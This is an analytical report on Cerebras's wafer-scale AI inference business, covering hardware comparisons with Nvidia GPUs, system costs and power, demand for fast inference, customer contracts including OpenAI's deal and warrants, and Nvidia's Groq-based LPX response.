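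*Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), by the investment firm Activant, is harsher: "Cerebras simply can't play in the world of high concurrency, frontier intelligence." It cites Google's TPU 8i, which can pool 331.8 terabytes of HBM across 1,152 chips, so that a trillion-weight model uses 0.3 percent of the memory and the rest is free for caches. This is a strong argument about cost at scale, but "can't" goes too far, because OpenAI has offered GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware since August.

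### The same area of silicon

One WSE-3 has about the same area as 29 B200 packages, so comparing them shows how each company uses the same amount of silicon. Nvidia rates each B200 at about 2.25 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic and 9 petaflops at four bits.

| | One WSE-3 | 29 B200s | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | 46,225 mm² | About 46,400 mm² | Equal |
| Arithmetic, 16-bit, dense | 15.6 petaflops | 65 petaflops | GPUs, 4 times |
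| Arithmetic, 16-bit, sparse | 125 petaflops | 131 petaflops | About equal |
| Arithmetic with four-bit weights, dense | 15.6 petaflops | 261 petaflops | GPUs, 17 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 232 TB/s | Wafer, 91 times |
| Memory for weights and caches | 44 GB | 5,220 GB | GPUs, 119 times |
| Power, including the server | About 25 kW | About 52 kW | GPUs use twice as much |

The sparse figures are nearly equal only because the companies assume different levels of sparsity. Xie and colleagues explain that Cerebras assumes its cores can skip seven of every eight multiplications, while Nvidia assumes half. Without those assumptions, the GPUs have four times Cerebras's arithmetic throughput. The gap widens at four bits because a B200 calculates faster with lower-precision numbers, whereas Cerebras expands four-bit weights to 16 bits before calculating.

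The wafer's owner therefore gives up most of the arithmetic and nearly all of the memory capacity in exchange for 91 times the bandwidth. That trade makes sense for serving a few users who want speed, but not thousands who don't. The comparison makes the GPUs look somewhat better than they should, because it leaves out the silicon in their HBM stacks.

Xie and colleagues estimate that 29 B200s, which have about as much silicon as one CS-3, would cost far more because each B200 needs costly memory and packaging. They calculate that the price of 24 CS-3s would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300s. The 24 wafers would have about 1 terabyte of memory in total, compared with about 100 terabytes for the five racks. After loading DeepSeek V4, each rack would still have more than 19 terabytes free for caches.

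### What a system costs to buy and run

Estimates of the price of a Cerebras system vary widely. Yung (2024), in a profile for Contrary Research, put it at "upwards of $1.5 million", and unconfirmed reports go as high as $3 million. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts of a CS-3 and its memory server cost $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose. The processed wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of the current total. Custom power modules cost nearly as much as the wafer, and Cerebras also pays for a special set of masks for each batch of wafers to wire around defects.

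SemiAnalysis's figure of $20 million for 40 systems comes to $500,000 each, close to the cost of the parts. This is a fair guide to what Cerebras spends to equip its own cloud. A customer who buys the hardware presumably pays much more, so the table of wafer costs above includes a higher price.

Cerebras looked cheaper on token prices than on system prices, at least at first. Yung reports that when Cerebras opened its inference service in 2024, it charged 60 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 70B, which it advertised as a fifth of the price of H100 services. It undercut Amazon by up to 39 percent and Microsoft's Azure by up to 83 percent. Those prices are a weak guide to its costs, because a new service may sell below cost to attract users. They are also little help in estimating costs for the trillion-weight models of 2026, which need many more wafers.

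#### The claim of lower power

Cerebras lists lower cost among the main benefits of its systems. It argues that power is the largest operating expense in AI computing, that moving data between chips uses a lot of it, and that a wafer avoids much of that movement. In its risk factors, it tells investors that "we sell a premium solution" and that rivals' products may cost less "by certain measures". It adds that prices could fall if buyers decide that many different systems are good enough.

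Both statements can be true, because the energy argument depends on the number of users. In He and colleagues' single-user tests, the previous wafer used less energy per token than an eight-GPU server. With many users, the result reverses. A megawatt shared by 256 people at 1,000 tokens per second each comes to 3.9 joules per token. A GPU producing 12,587 tokens per second at about 1.8 kilowatts, the B200's share of its server's power, uses about 0.14. The models differ and the GPU's users wait much longer, but those differences are too small to explain a gap of nearly 30 times. The wafer saves energy compared with a GPU serving equally few users, but most operators run GPUs with more users than that.

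The system's power draw is also an estimate. Xie and colleagues give 25 kilowatts for the wafer assembly, and SemiAnalysis later gave 23 kilowatts for a whole CS-3. Neither figure includes the power needed to chill the cooling water. According to Xie and colleagues, a CS-3 needs water at about 21°C, while Nvidia's GB200 racks accept water at up to 45°C, which is warm enough that outside air can cool it for much of the year. Cerebras's Oklahoma data centre has a 6,000-ton chiller plant to cool its water.

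Cerebras's next system, the CS-4, doesn't support the company's expectation that its efficiency advantage will "endure across future generations". SemiAnalysis thinks the CS-4 improves performance per watt slightly at best, because it doubles the speed by roughly doubling the power. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports a larger gain for Nvidia over the same period, with early samples of its next rack delivering 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek R1. The CS-4 does better on purchase cost. SemiAnalysis expects each wafer to cost about the same to build as before, so a customer would get twice the speed for similar money.

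### Will users pay more for speed?

Feldman answers doubts about demand by asking, "How big is the market for slow search?" According to *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026), he asked this at a side event during an Nvidia conference to argue that fast inference will grow from a niche into most of the market. The comparison with search leaves out price. Google doesn't charge extra for fast results, so nobody has a reason to choose slow ones, but AI companies charge extra for speed and sell slower service at a discount. Xie and colleagues note that the same model now comes in fast, priority, standard and batch versions.

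#### What surcharges show

Anthropic promised 2.5 times the speed from a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 and charged six times the standard price for it. Xie and colleagues write that in April 2026 their own firm spent 80 percent of its AI budget, which peaked at $10 million a year, on the fast mode. Many of the firm's engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. Xie and colleagues believe the fast mode was Anthropic's most profitable product, although they measured its speed falling from over 100 tokens per second to about 70, compared with 40 for the standard version.

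A rough calculation shows why an engineer might pay. If the standard price is $25 per million output tokens, a 20,000-token reply costs 50 cents and takes 500 seconds at 40 tokens per second. In fast mode, it costs $3 and takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second. The customer pays $2.50 more to save five minutes, or $30 per hour saved, which is cheap if a programmer is sitting idle. If fast mode runs at only 70 tokens per second, each hour saved costs $42, which is still less than many programmers cost.

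One heavy user of AI doesn't show that there is a market, but other observers also see people paying for speed. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) write in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* that fast modes may bring higher profit margins, and that OpenAI and other leading developers are therefore evaluating specialised hardware. Sacra reports that Cerebras's fast-inference cloud business nearly quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

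Cerebras faces a problem because operators can sell a fast mode without a wafer-scale chip. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that fast mode uses no "secret hardware". The operator runs the same chips with smaller batches and charges more because each chip produces fewer tokens per hour. The surcharge shows that people will pay to go from 40 tokens per second to 100, but not what they would pay to go from 100 to 1,000.

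Each further gain in speed also saves less time. For the 20,000-token reply, going from 40 to 100 tokens per second saves five minutes, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves three. SemiAnalysis expects the CS-4 to raise speeds on leading models from 2,000 to 4,000, which would save five seconds. Higher speeds are worth much more if developers use them to let models reason for longer, as Cerebras argues they will.

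#### Speed against quality

Some people will even accept a weaker model to avoid waiting. Cerebras's prospectus reproduces social media replies from April 2025 to the question of why anyone still used OpenAI's GPT-4o when the stronger o3 was available. Nearly all the replies mention speed, but Cerebras chose which ones to print, so they don't show how common this preference is.

Customers of Cerebras's early OpenAI deployment also had to choose between speed and accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras's wafers, scored about 56 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, according to Activant. The full GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72 percent. On hard tasks, a gap of that size could cancel much of the benefit of faster answers, because programmers have to ask again when an answer is wrong. This is less of a problem now that GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras,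 because users no longer have to switch to a small model to get the speed.

#### Coding and voice

Programmers who work back and forth with an AI tool are the clearest example of customers who pay for speed, since their time and wages are easy to count. Burke quotes Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, as saying that coding has "completely transformed the importance of speed", because an agent that works in many rounds makes the programmer wait during each one.

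Voice assistants have a stricter limit on delay, but they need extra speed only before the reply begins. People speak at only a few tokens per second, so any GPU can keep up after that. If a model reasons for 1,000 tokens before it speaks, the pause lasts ten seconds at 100 tokens per second and one second at 1,000. A fast system therefore lets a voice assistant reason before it answers, but adds little for a simple assistant that replies at once.

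#### Agents that work unattended

Much of the growth in AI use comes from agents, many of which run unattended. SemiAnalysis reports that long, many-step agent tasks now dominate inference traffic, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. Users gain nothing by paying more for speed on a job that runs overnight. Cerebras's own prospectus describes engineers as "supervising fleets of AI coding agents". Someone running ten agents can check one while the others work, and may care more about their total cost than about how fast each one runs.

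Cerebras replies that an agent's steps depend on each other. The agent has to plan before it writes and write before it tests, so the delays add up and extra machines can't reduce the total time. This is true whether or not anyone is watching. If the steps generate 10 million tokens one after another, they take about 28 hours at 100 tokens per second and less than three at 1,000. A company fixing a fault in a live service, or a research team whose next experiment depends on the last, could easily justify paying for the extra speed.

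Faster inference shortens only the time a job spends generating tokens. If an agent spends 60 percent of its time on that and the rest running programs and waiting for other systems, making the model ten times as fast speeds up the whole job only 2.2 times. Speed is worth most to an agent when its steps can't run in parallel, its tools respond quickly and somebody needs the result soon. Jobs without a deadline can run on the hardware that produces the cheapest tokens, which at present is a GPU with a large batch.

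## Who are the customers, and what have they committed to buy?

Two related customers in Abu Dhabi supplied 86 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, while OpenAI accounts for most of the future revenue it has under contract. OpenAI has agreed to buy computing worth more than $20 billion, about 39 times Cerebras's total revenue in 2025. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have signed agreements too, but Cerebras hasn't disclosed what they will pay.

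### The Abu Dhabi customers

OpenAI and Amazon, the two customers Cerebras's founders single out in their letter to investors, contributed little to its 2025 revenue. OpenAI signed its contract in December 2025, and Amazon signed in March 2026. The table converts Cerebras's reported percentages into dollars.

| Customer | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | $246.7 million (85%) | $122.4 million (24%) |
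| MBZUAI | Not given separately | $316.2 million (62%) |
| Everyone else | $43.5 million at most | $71.4 million (14%) |

G42 is a technology group with companies in energy, finance, cloud computing, security and healthcare. MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is devoted entirely to AI. Cerebras tells investors that the two count as related parties under accounting rules, so they aren't independent sources of demand. Their combined share of revenue in 2025 was slightly higher than G42's alone in 2024, so the fall in G42's own share, from 85 percent to 24 percent, doesn't show that Cerebras diversified.

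Their purchases are also weak evidence that customers will pay for fast answers. Both have worked with Cerebras on training as well as inference, and the United Arab Emirates has a national strategy to build its own AI industry. Sales to everyone else came to $71.4 million, including sales to all the coding, research and voice companies that Cerebras cites as examples of demand for speed.

Cerebras says its top ten customers increased their combined spending by about 80 percent within a year of their first purchase. Because 86 percent of revenue comes from Abu Dhabi, this figure probably reflects G42 and MBZUAI much more than the other eight.

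Cerebras also relied on the two customers for cash. Both paid large sums in advance for systems, which probably explains how Cerebras's operations brought in $452 million of cash in 2024 despite an operating loss. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed 77.9 percent of the money customers had yet to pay.

Cerebras has also given G42, an early customer, generous terms on its shares. It issued G42 two warrants, in December 2025 and April 2026, for a total of 3.5 million shares at one cent each, and G42 exercised both in full. At the IPO price those shares were worth $650 million, more than the $369 million that G42 contributed to revenue in 2024 and 2025 combined. They were worth less when Cerebras issued the warrants, though, and G42 may buy much more from Cerebras in future.

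#### The security review

G42 was both an investor in Cerebras and a customer. US government scrutiny stalled the first IPO, as Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg recount in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. US officials had worried for years about G42's past ties to Chinese companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States handled the review. It can block foreign investments in American companies, or attach conditions to them, on security grounds.

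The committee cleared G42's investment in March 2025, but Cerebras didn't withdraw its filing until October. The review is therefore a better explanation for the delay than for the withdrawal. By October, a private funding round had left Cerebras with no urgent need to sell shares to the public.

### OpenAI's purchase

OpenAI and Cerebras signed their agreement in December 2025 and announced it in January. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally invested in Cerebras years earlier.

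The agreement commits OpenAI to buy 750 megawatts (MW) of inference capacity, which Cerebras expects to install in stages from 2026 to 2028. Each stage runs for three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to five, so payments could continue into the early 2030s. OpenAI must pay for the capacity even if it goes unused, and it also reimburses some data centre costs. It has an option to buy another 1,250 MW for installation by the end of 2030, which would be worth another $33 billion at the same price per megawatt.

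The number of machines needed to fill the 750 MW order depends on how much power each model draws. SemiAnalysis estimates 40 CS-3s per megawatt, which implies about 30,000 wafers for the full order. OpenAI would then pay about $667,000 per wafer over the whole term, compared with an estimated $450,000 for the parts of each system. The CS-4 draws more power, so about 17,000 wafers would fill the order, at a similar cost each. That would make the order more profitable for Cerebras if OpenAI pays the same per megawatt.

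#### Why the reported value doubled

The first reports valued OpenAI's deal with Cerebras at more than $10 billion, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) traces to anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In April, The Information reported more than $20 billion, possibly rising to $30 billion, according to Particle News' *Cerebras files for IPO as reports tie OpenAI to multibillion dollar deal*. Cerebras then put the deal's value at "more than $20 billion" in its prospectus.

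The January reports and the prospectus both describe 750 MW, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have placed a bigger order between the two. More likely, the first figure was too low. It may have left out the reimbursed data centre costs or the later years of each stage, but this is a guess.

Cerebras's accounts support the higher value. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported $25.4 billion in "remaining performance obligations", which is contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned. If OpenAI's contract were worth only $10 billion, other customers would have to account for the remaining $15 billion, and Cerebras has announced nothing else of that size.

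#### The loan and the right to cancel

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest in January 2026 to help it expand engineering, manufacturing and data centres. Cerebras will repay the loan in equal instalments over three years, starting after it has delivered all of the first 250 MW. It can repay in computing capacity or hardware instead of cash, which makes the loan much like an advance payment. OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid this way.

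OpenAI's commitment to buy depends on Cerebras providing the capacity by set dates, across a set number of data centres, each with a minimum size. If Cerebras misses those dates, or its service falls far enough below the agreed standard, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately, and OpenAI can take control of any loan money still in the bank.

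Cerebras doesn't fully control whether it meets the dates, because it leases its data centres from other companies. It warns that a landlord's delay may not excuse Cerebras's own, and that any penalties the landlord pays may not cover Cerebras's losses. It also says that many data centre developers lack experience with every phase of such projects, and that it has already had disputes with some. The leases are long and hard to end early. If OpenAI cancelled because a data centre was late, Cerebras could lose its largest customer and have to repay the loan while still owing rent.

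#### The ban on selling to rivals

Cerebras has agreed not to sell certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of OpenAI. It doesn't name them in its warning to investors, but says the restriction could keep it from working with leading AI companies and make it harder to diversify.

The ban could matter a great deal because few companies can place orders as large as OpenAI's, and most of the ones that run leading models compete with OpenAI. Feldman gave Anthropic as one of two examples when he argued that demand exceeded supply. If Anthropic is on OpenAI's list, its shortage of computing offers Cerebras little or no opportunity. The later agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft suggest that Cerebras can still work with large cloud companies, at least for some products.

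#### The warrant

OpenAI's warrant entitles it to buy up to 33.4 million shares, which it earns in steps, for $0.00001 each, or $334 in total. The shares would be worth $6.2 billion at the IPO price and would make up about 11 percent of the company on a fully diluted basis.

| Condition | Shares | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the $1 billion loan (met in January 2026) | 4.5 million | $0.8 billion |
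| Cerebras's average market value over 30 days passes $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees, whichever comes first | 5.6 million | $1.0 billion |
| Delivery dates for capacity, up to the full 2,000 MW | 23.4 million | $4.3 billion |
| **Total** | **33.4 million** | **$6.2 billion** |

The $40 billion condition was easy to meet because it corresponds to a share price close to the IPO price. Most of the shares depend on deliveries, and OpenAI gets all of them only if it takes up the whole option. If the delivery shares vest in proportion to capacity, the committed 750 MW would bring OpenAI's total to about 18.8 million shares, worth $3.5 billion at the IPO price. That would amount to a discount of about 17 percent on a $20 billion purchase.

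The warrant expires in December 2035, or within days of OpenAI having no more purchases or payments outstanding. It gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying and to want Cerebras to succeed. It also makes the contract weaker evidence of what fast inference is worth, because OpenAI can recover part of what it pays from Cerebras's shareholders.

#### How warrants reduce revenue

Accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a price cut. If a customer pays $100 in cash and receives shares worth $15, the company reports $85 of revenue. Cerebras began making this deduction in the first quarter of 2026 and spreads it over the life of each contract.

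Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $210.8 million after a deduction of $36.4 million for customers' warrants, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) puts core revenue, the company's own measure, at $230.9 million. Core revenue is only $20.1 million higher because it adds back the warrants but leaves out data centre costs that customers reimburse.

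| Third quarter of 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue before the warrant deduction | 247.2 |
| Warrant deduction | −36.4 |
| **Revenue under US accounting rules** | **210.8** |
| Warrant deduction added back | +36.4 |
| Reimbursed data centre costs (implied) | −16.3 |
| **Core revenue** | **230.9** |

Leaving out the reimbursed costs makes sense, because Cerebras is only passing on a bill. Adding back the warrants is harder to justify. Core revenue is closer to what customers pay in cash, but it doesn't account for how the shares reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company. The warrant deduction was about 15 percent of revenue in that quarter.

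Even the official figure may understate the cost. Under the rules, a company generally values a warrant on the day it grants it, so later rises in the share price don't increase the deduction. Cerebras bought back shares from employees at about $36 in December 2025 and sold new ones to investors at about $89 in early 2026. At those prices, all of OpenAI's shares would have been worth $1.2 billion or $3.0 billion, compared with $6.2 billion at the IPO.

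#### What OpenAI runs on the wafers

In January, OpenAI said it would use Cerebras's chips for ChatGPT. By the time of the IPO, Cerebras's main example of this was the coding model Codex-Spark. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 Sol in August, which shows that it wants the wafers for more than a specialised coding tool. But the wafers run the model's Ultrafast mode, and OpenAI still serves GPT-5.6 Sol on other hardware at ordinary speeds.

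The two companies have also agreed to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras processors together. That could help with the wafer's main weakness, since a model with a smaller KV cache needs fewer wafers per user. But OpenAI may shift work elsewhere over time, as it is developing its own chip.

### Amazon's term sheet

In March 2026, Cerebras signed a term sheet with Amazon Web Services (AWS), setting out the main points of a deal before the full contracts. AWS plans to install Cerebras systems in its own data centres, the first of the largest cloud companies to do so.

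The binding parts of the term sheet cover pricing, exclusivity, a minimum amount of capacity and a first lease lasting several years. Cerebras describes the minimum as its own commitment to AWS, so it appears to guarantee AWS's supply of systems more than Cerebras's sales. Cerebras doesn't give the size or value of the lease in its account of the deal. At the time of the IPO, the companies still had to negotiate the final contracts, and Cerebras warned that they might fail to agree. It isn't clear whether they have signed since.

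AWS also gets a warrant, but on much less generous terms than OpenAI's. It covers 2.7 million shares at $100 each, so AWS would pay $270 million for shares worth $499 million at the IPO price, a gain of $229 million. The shares vest mainly if AWS buys far more than the first lease provides. AWS has committed to that lease, but not to the larger purchases Cerebras hopes for.

The plan to run prefill on Amazon's Trainium chips leaves Cerebras's wafers with the work they do best, but it also means AWS needs fewer wafers.

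The service had not opened by the end of November. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) said it expected to be available on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from many developers, in the first quarter of 2027. That would be about a year after the term sheet. Customers may be able to use a system that divides the work in this way sooner. On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced one that uses Nvidia's GPUs for prefill, and said it would be available in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026.

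### Meta and smaller customers

Meta chose Cerebras in April 2025 as one of the suppliers of fast inference for its Llama API, which gives developers online access to Meta's Llama models. The companies didn't disclose the deal's value. Cerebras's accounts show $71.4 million in 2025 revenue from all customers outside Abu Dhabi, so Meta contributed at most that much, and probably much less.

It is unclear whether Cerebras's partnership with Meta continues. In its prospectus, Cerebras mentions Meta as an example of a company with voice applications but leaves it out of the list of significant customers, which names OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS. Its chief executive also didn't mention Meta in a statement on the second-quarter results that named OpenAI, AWS, the chipmaker AMD and the security company CrowdStrike.

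Cerebras also announced new cloud agreements in the second quarter with Cognition and Lovable, two companies that sell AI programming tools. They fit its pitch better than a university in Abu Dhabi does, because their users wait while a model writes code. But young companies like these are also riskier customers. Cerebras warns that many buyers of its cloud service are start-ups that need a lot of capital and may not survive. Its cloud contracts, apart from OpenAI's, also tend to be much shorter than its data centre leases, so it could have to find new users for the same machines several times before a lease ends.

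### Microsoft and Oracle

Cerebras announced agreements with two more cloud companies alongside its third-quarter results on 12 November. Oracle will offer Cerebras's inference technology in a service due to open in 2027, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (*发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%*, 2026). The report describes the other company only as one of the world's three largest cloud companies, with more details to come the following year.

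That partner is Microsoft. Feldman told CNBC that the agreement could bring in revenue from the first quarter of 2027, as EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) reports. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026) counts Microsoft as the third cloud giant to choose Cerebras's hardware, after AWS and Oracle. These details all come from Cerebras's side and don't include a price, quantity or product name.

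Before the IPO, customers could already buy Cerebras's inference service through Microsoft's online marketplace, as they could through Amazon's. A marketplace listing doesn't commit the cloud company to buy anything. The new agreement with Microsoft appears to go further, since Feldman expects revenue from it by a particular date.

Wheatley doubts that the new agreements are large, because Cerebras's backlog barely grew. International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026) reports a backlog of $26.1 billion, $0.7 billion more than three months earlier. Cerebras also earned about $0.2 billion from the backlog during the quarter, so it probably added about $0.9 billion of new commitments across all customers.

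This argument is reasonable for deals that Cerebras signed before the end of September, but it doesn't apply to Microsoft. Feldman told analysts on 12 November that the companies had signed about a month earlier, after the quarter ended. The $26.1 billion therefore shouldn't include Microsoft's agreement, and the next quarterly report will be a better guide to the size of that deal.

### What is firm and what is not

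If OpenAI's contract accounts for at least $20 billion of the $26.1 billion backlog, all other customers combined have committed to buy at most about $6 billion. The table lists separately what customers have agreed to buy, what they may buy later, and what Cerebras has announced without giving terms.

| Customer | Contracted | Optional or conditional | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 750 MW in 2026–2028, worth over $20 billion, if Cerebras delivers on time | 1,250 MW more by the end of 2030 | Joint design of future models and hardware |
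| Amazon | A first lease of several years, value undisclosed | Larger purchases, which would earn AWS its warrant | Service on Bedrock, expected in early 2027 |
| Microsoft | An agreement signed around October 2026, value undisclosed | Not disclosed | Revenue from early 2027, with details to follow |
| Oracle | An agreement, value undisclosed | Not disclosed | Service due in 2027 |
| G42 and MBZUAI | Future orders not disclosed | Not disclosed | Cerebras expects substantial further revenue |
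| Meta | Nothing disclosed | Not disclosed | Llama API partnership of April 2025, present status unclear |
| Cognition and Lovable | Cloud agreements, values undisclosed | Not disclosed | None |

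## How have Nvidia and other chipmakers responded?

Nvidia, whose GPUs Cerebras compares itself with, now also makes a chip that keeps models in SRAM, as Cerebras's wafer does. It licensed the design from Groq, a smaller company, and put the chip into full production in August 2026. Most other chipmakers are trying to undercut Nvidia on cost.

### The deal with Groq

Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia in what it calls a non-exclusive deal. The date comes from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's copy of the announcement, *Groq and Nvidia Enter Non-Exclusive Inference Technology Licensing Agreement*. This was nearly five months before Cerebras's IPO and in the same month that OpenAI signed its contract with Cerebras. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees moved to Nvidia. Nvidia did not legally acquire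 Groq, which remains an independent company with a new chief executive and still runs its cloud service.

Groq's statement doesn't give a price, but CNBC reported a figure of about $20 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) use the same figure in *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report, and say that Nvidia hired most of Groq's team. They describe the deal as almost an acquisition, and think regulators would probably have blocked a formal one because of Nvidia's market share. According to Patel and Singh, it was the largest transaction in Nvidia's history. Nvidia could easily afford it, since $20 billion was about eight weeks of its profit at the time.

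### Many small chips instead of one large one

Groq's processor, the language processing unit (LPU), has no HBM, so an operator links enough LPUs to hold a whole model in SRAM. The first version held 230 megabytes. Patel and Singh report that a 70-billion-weight model needed about 576 chips in nine racks, which gave each user about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times the speed of an H100. Groq never sold the second version because its links ran too slowly. Nvidia sells the third as the Groq 3 LPU, with 500 megabytes on a die nearly as large as a factory can print.

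When a model is spread over hundreds of chips, delays between them can easily cancel out the benefit of fast memory. In an ordinary network, chips lose time choosing a link and checking that the receiver is ready. NVIDIA says Groq's compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions, plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. An LPU can therefore send data as soon as it is ready, and the next LPU can use it on arrival. The compiler also divides results into 320-byte pieces, so an LPU can send the first pieces while it calculates the rest.

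This makes it practical to split each layer across many LPUs, which Cerebras can't do across wafers because the wafers' external links are too slow. The table compares Nvidia's LPX, a rack of LPUs, with Cerebras's newest system.

| | CS-4 rack | LPX rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 3 wafers | 256 LPUs |
| SRAM | 132 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 129.6 PB/s | 38.4 PB/s |
| Dense arithmetic | About 94 petaflops at 16 bits | About 307 petaflops at 8 bits |
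| External links, per processor | 300 GB/s | About 1,300 GB/s |
| Processors to hold 70 billion weights at 8 bits | 2 | 140 |
| Processors to hold 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 23 | 2,000 |
| Racks to hold 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 8 | 8 |

A Groq LPU has less than a fiftieth of the area of a Cerebras wafer but more than four times the external bandwidth. Cerebras avoids most traffic between chips by making the chip bigger, while Groq makes that traffic fast and predictable.

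Cerebras may need fewer racks than Nvidia when it stores weights in four bits. The current LPU calculates in eight bits, and Patel and colleagues don't expect it to support Nvidia's four-bit format until the next version. If the current LPU also has to store weights in eight bits, a trillion-weight model would need eight LPX racks but four CS-4 racks. Groq's fixed schedule makes the chip harder to program. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, the original chip needed close attention from programmers, and Groq designed it for an earlier kind of neural network.

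### What Nvidia built with it

Nvidia introduced the LPX in March 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). The LPX seems to have replaced the Rubin CPX, a chip Nvidia had planned for prefill. ServeTheHome writes that when reporters asked about the CPX, Nvidia's representatives said the company was concentrating on using LPUs to improve decode.

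The LPX supplements Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. A Rubin GPU can do about 25 times as much arithmetic as an LPU, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, so the GPUs handle prefill. Nvidia offers several ways to share the rest of the work. Some rely on each layer of a model having two parts: attention, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward block, which holds most of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are feed-forward blocks.

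| Arrangement | Work on the GPUs | Work on the LPX | What crosses between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by stage | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Split within layers | Prefill and attention | Feed-forward blocks | Intermediate results, at each full-attention layer |
| Draft and check | The large model, which checks guesses | A small draft model | Guessed tokens and corrections |

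Splitting the layers makes the best use of both memories. Patel and colleagues explain that a feed-forward block needs only the current token's numbers, so its work is predictable and suits Groq's fixed schedule. Attention depends on the growing KV cache, so it suits a GPU with plenty of HBM. Moving the feed-forward weights off the GPUs also leaves room for more users' caches. But data then has to cross a network repeatedly for every token. Operators can hide some of this delay by alternating two groups of requests, so that the GPUs work on one while the LPUs work on the other. This keeps the machines busy but doesn't shorten the wait for an individual token.

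#### Speed

Nvidia's main evidence is a test by Artificial Analysis on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion weights. The LPX generated 3,431 tokens per second for prompts of 100,000 tokens and 3,382 for prompts of 10,000. The result for the longer prompts directly challenges Cerebras, whose service has struggled with long prompts. In Nvidia's own test on coding questions, the median speed was 4,767 tokens per second.

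NVIDIA (2026) claims four times the responsiveness of the "nearest alternative platform", which it doesn't name. Cerebras's published speeds are for models other than the one Nvidia tested, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than twice as many weights, so the two companies' figures don't show whose system is faster. Nvidia also ran the LPX in its own data centre, and its account of the test doesn't include how many people could get that speed at once.

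Memory bandwidth doesn't limit the LPX either. Even with 16-bit weights, the rack could read Gemma more than 600,000 times a second, so 3,431 tokens a second is only about half a percent of what its bandwidth would allow. The CS-4's threefold lead in bandwidth is therefore a poor guide to how the two would compare.

Nvidia has published only projections for the largest models. It claims that adding LPX racks to Rubin gives up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. One of its charts uses a hypothetical version of gpt-oss-120b, scaled up to 2 trillion parameters. Cerebras is ahead on the largest models because OpenAI already offers GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers.

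#### Availability

Nvidia announced on 24 August, six days after Cerebras introduced the CS-4, that the LPX was in full production, but it isn't clear whether any outside customer was running one by the time Nvidia reported its results in November. Nebius, the first cloud company to adopt the LPX, said only that it "plans to bring" it to its service. In the headlines of its November results, Nvidia said that the Rubin rack had shipped but didn't mention the LPX.

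### What this means for Cerebras

Nvidia now argues for speed much as Cerebras does, with similar arithmetic about how long an agent takes to respond. Danila Shtan, Nebius's chief technology officer, calls generation, also known as decode, the phase that "determines how responsive an AI system actually is". Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* describes GPUs as "a suboptimal fit" for decode and Nvidia's LPX as a clear move beyond GPU-only inference.

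Nvidia also expects customers to pay a premium for fast inference. It bases its revenue projections on prices of $45 and $150 per million tokens for its two top tiers, compared with $6 for a lower one, though these are a seller's assumptions.

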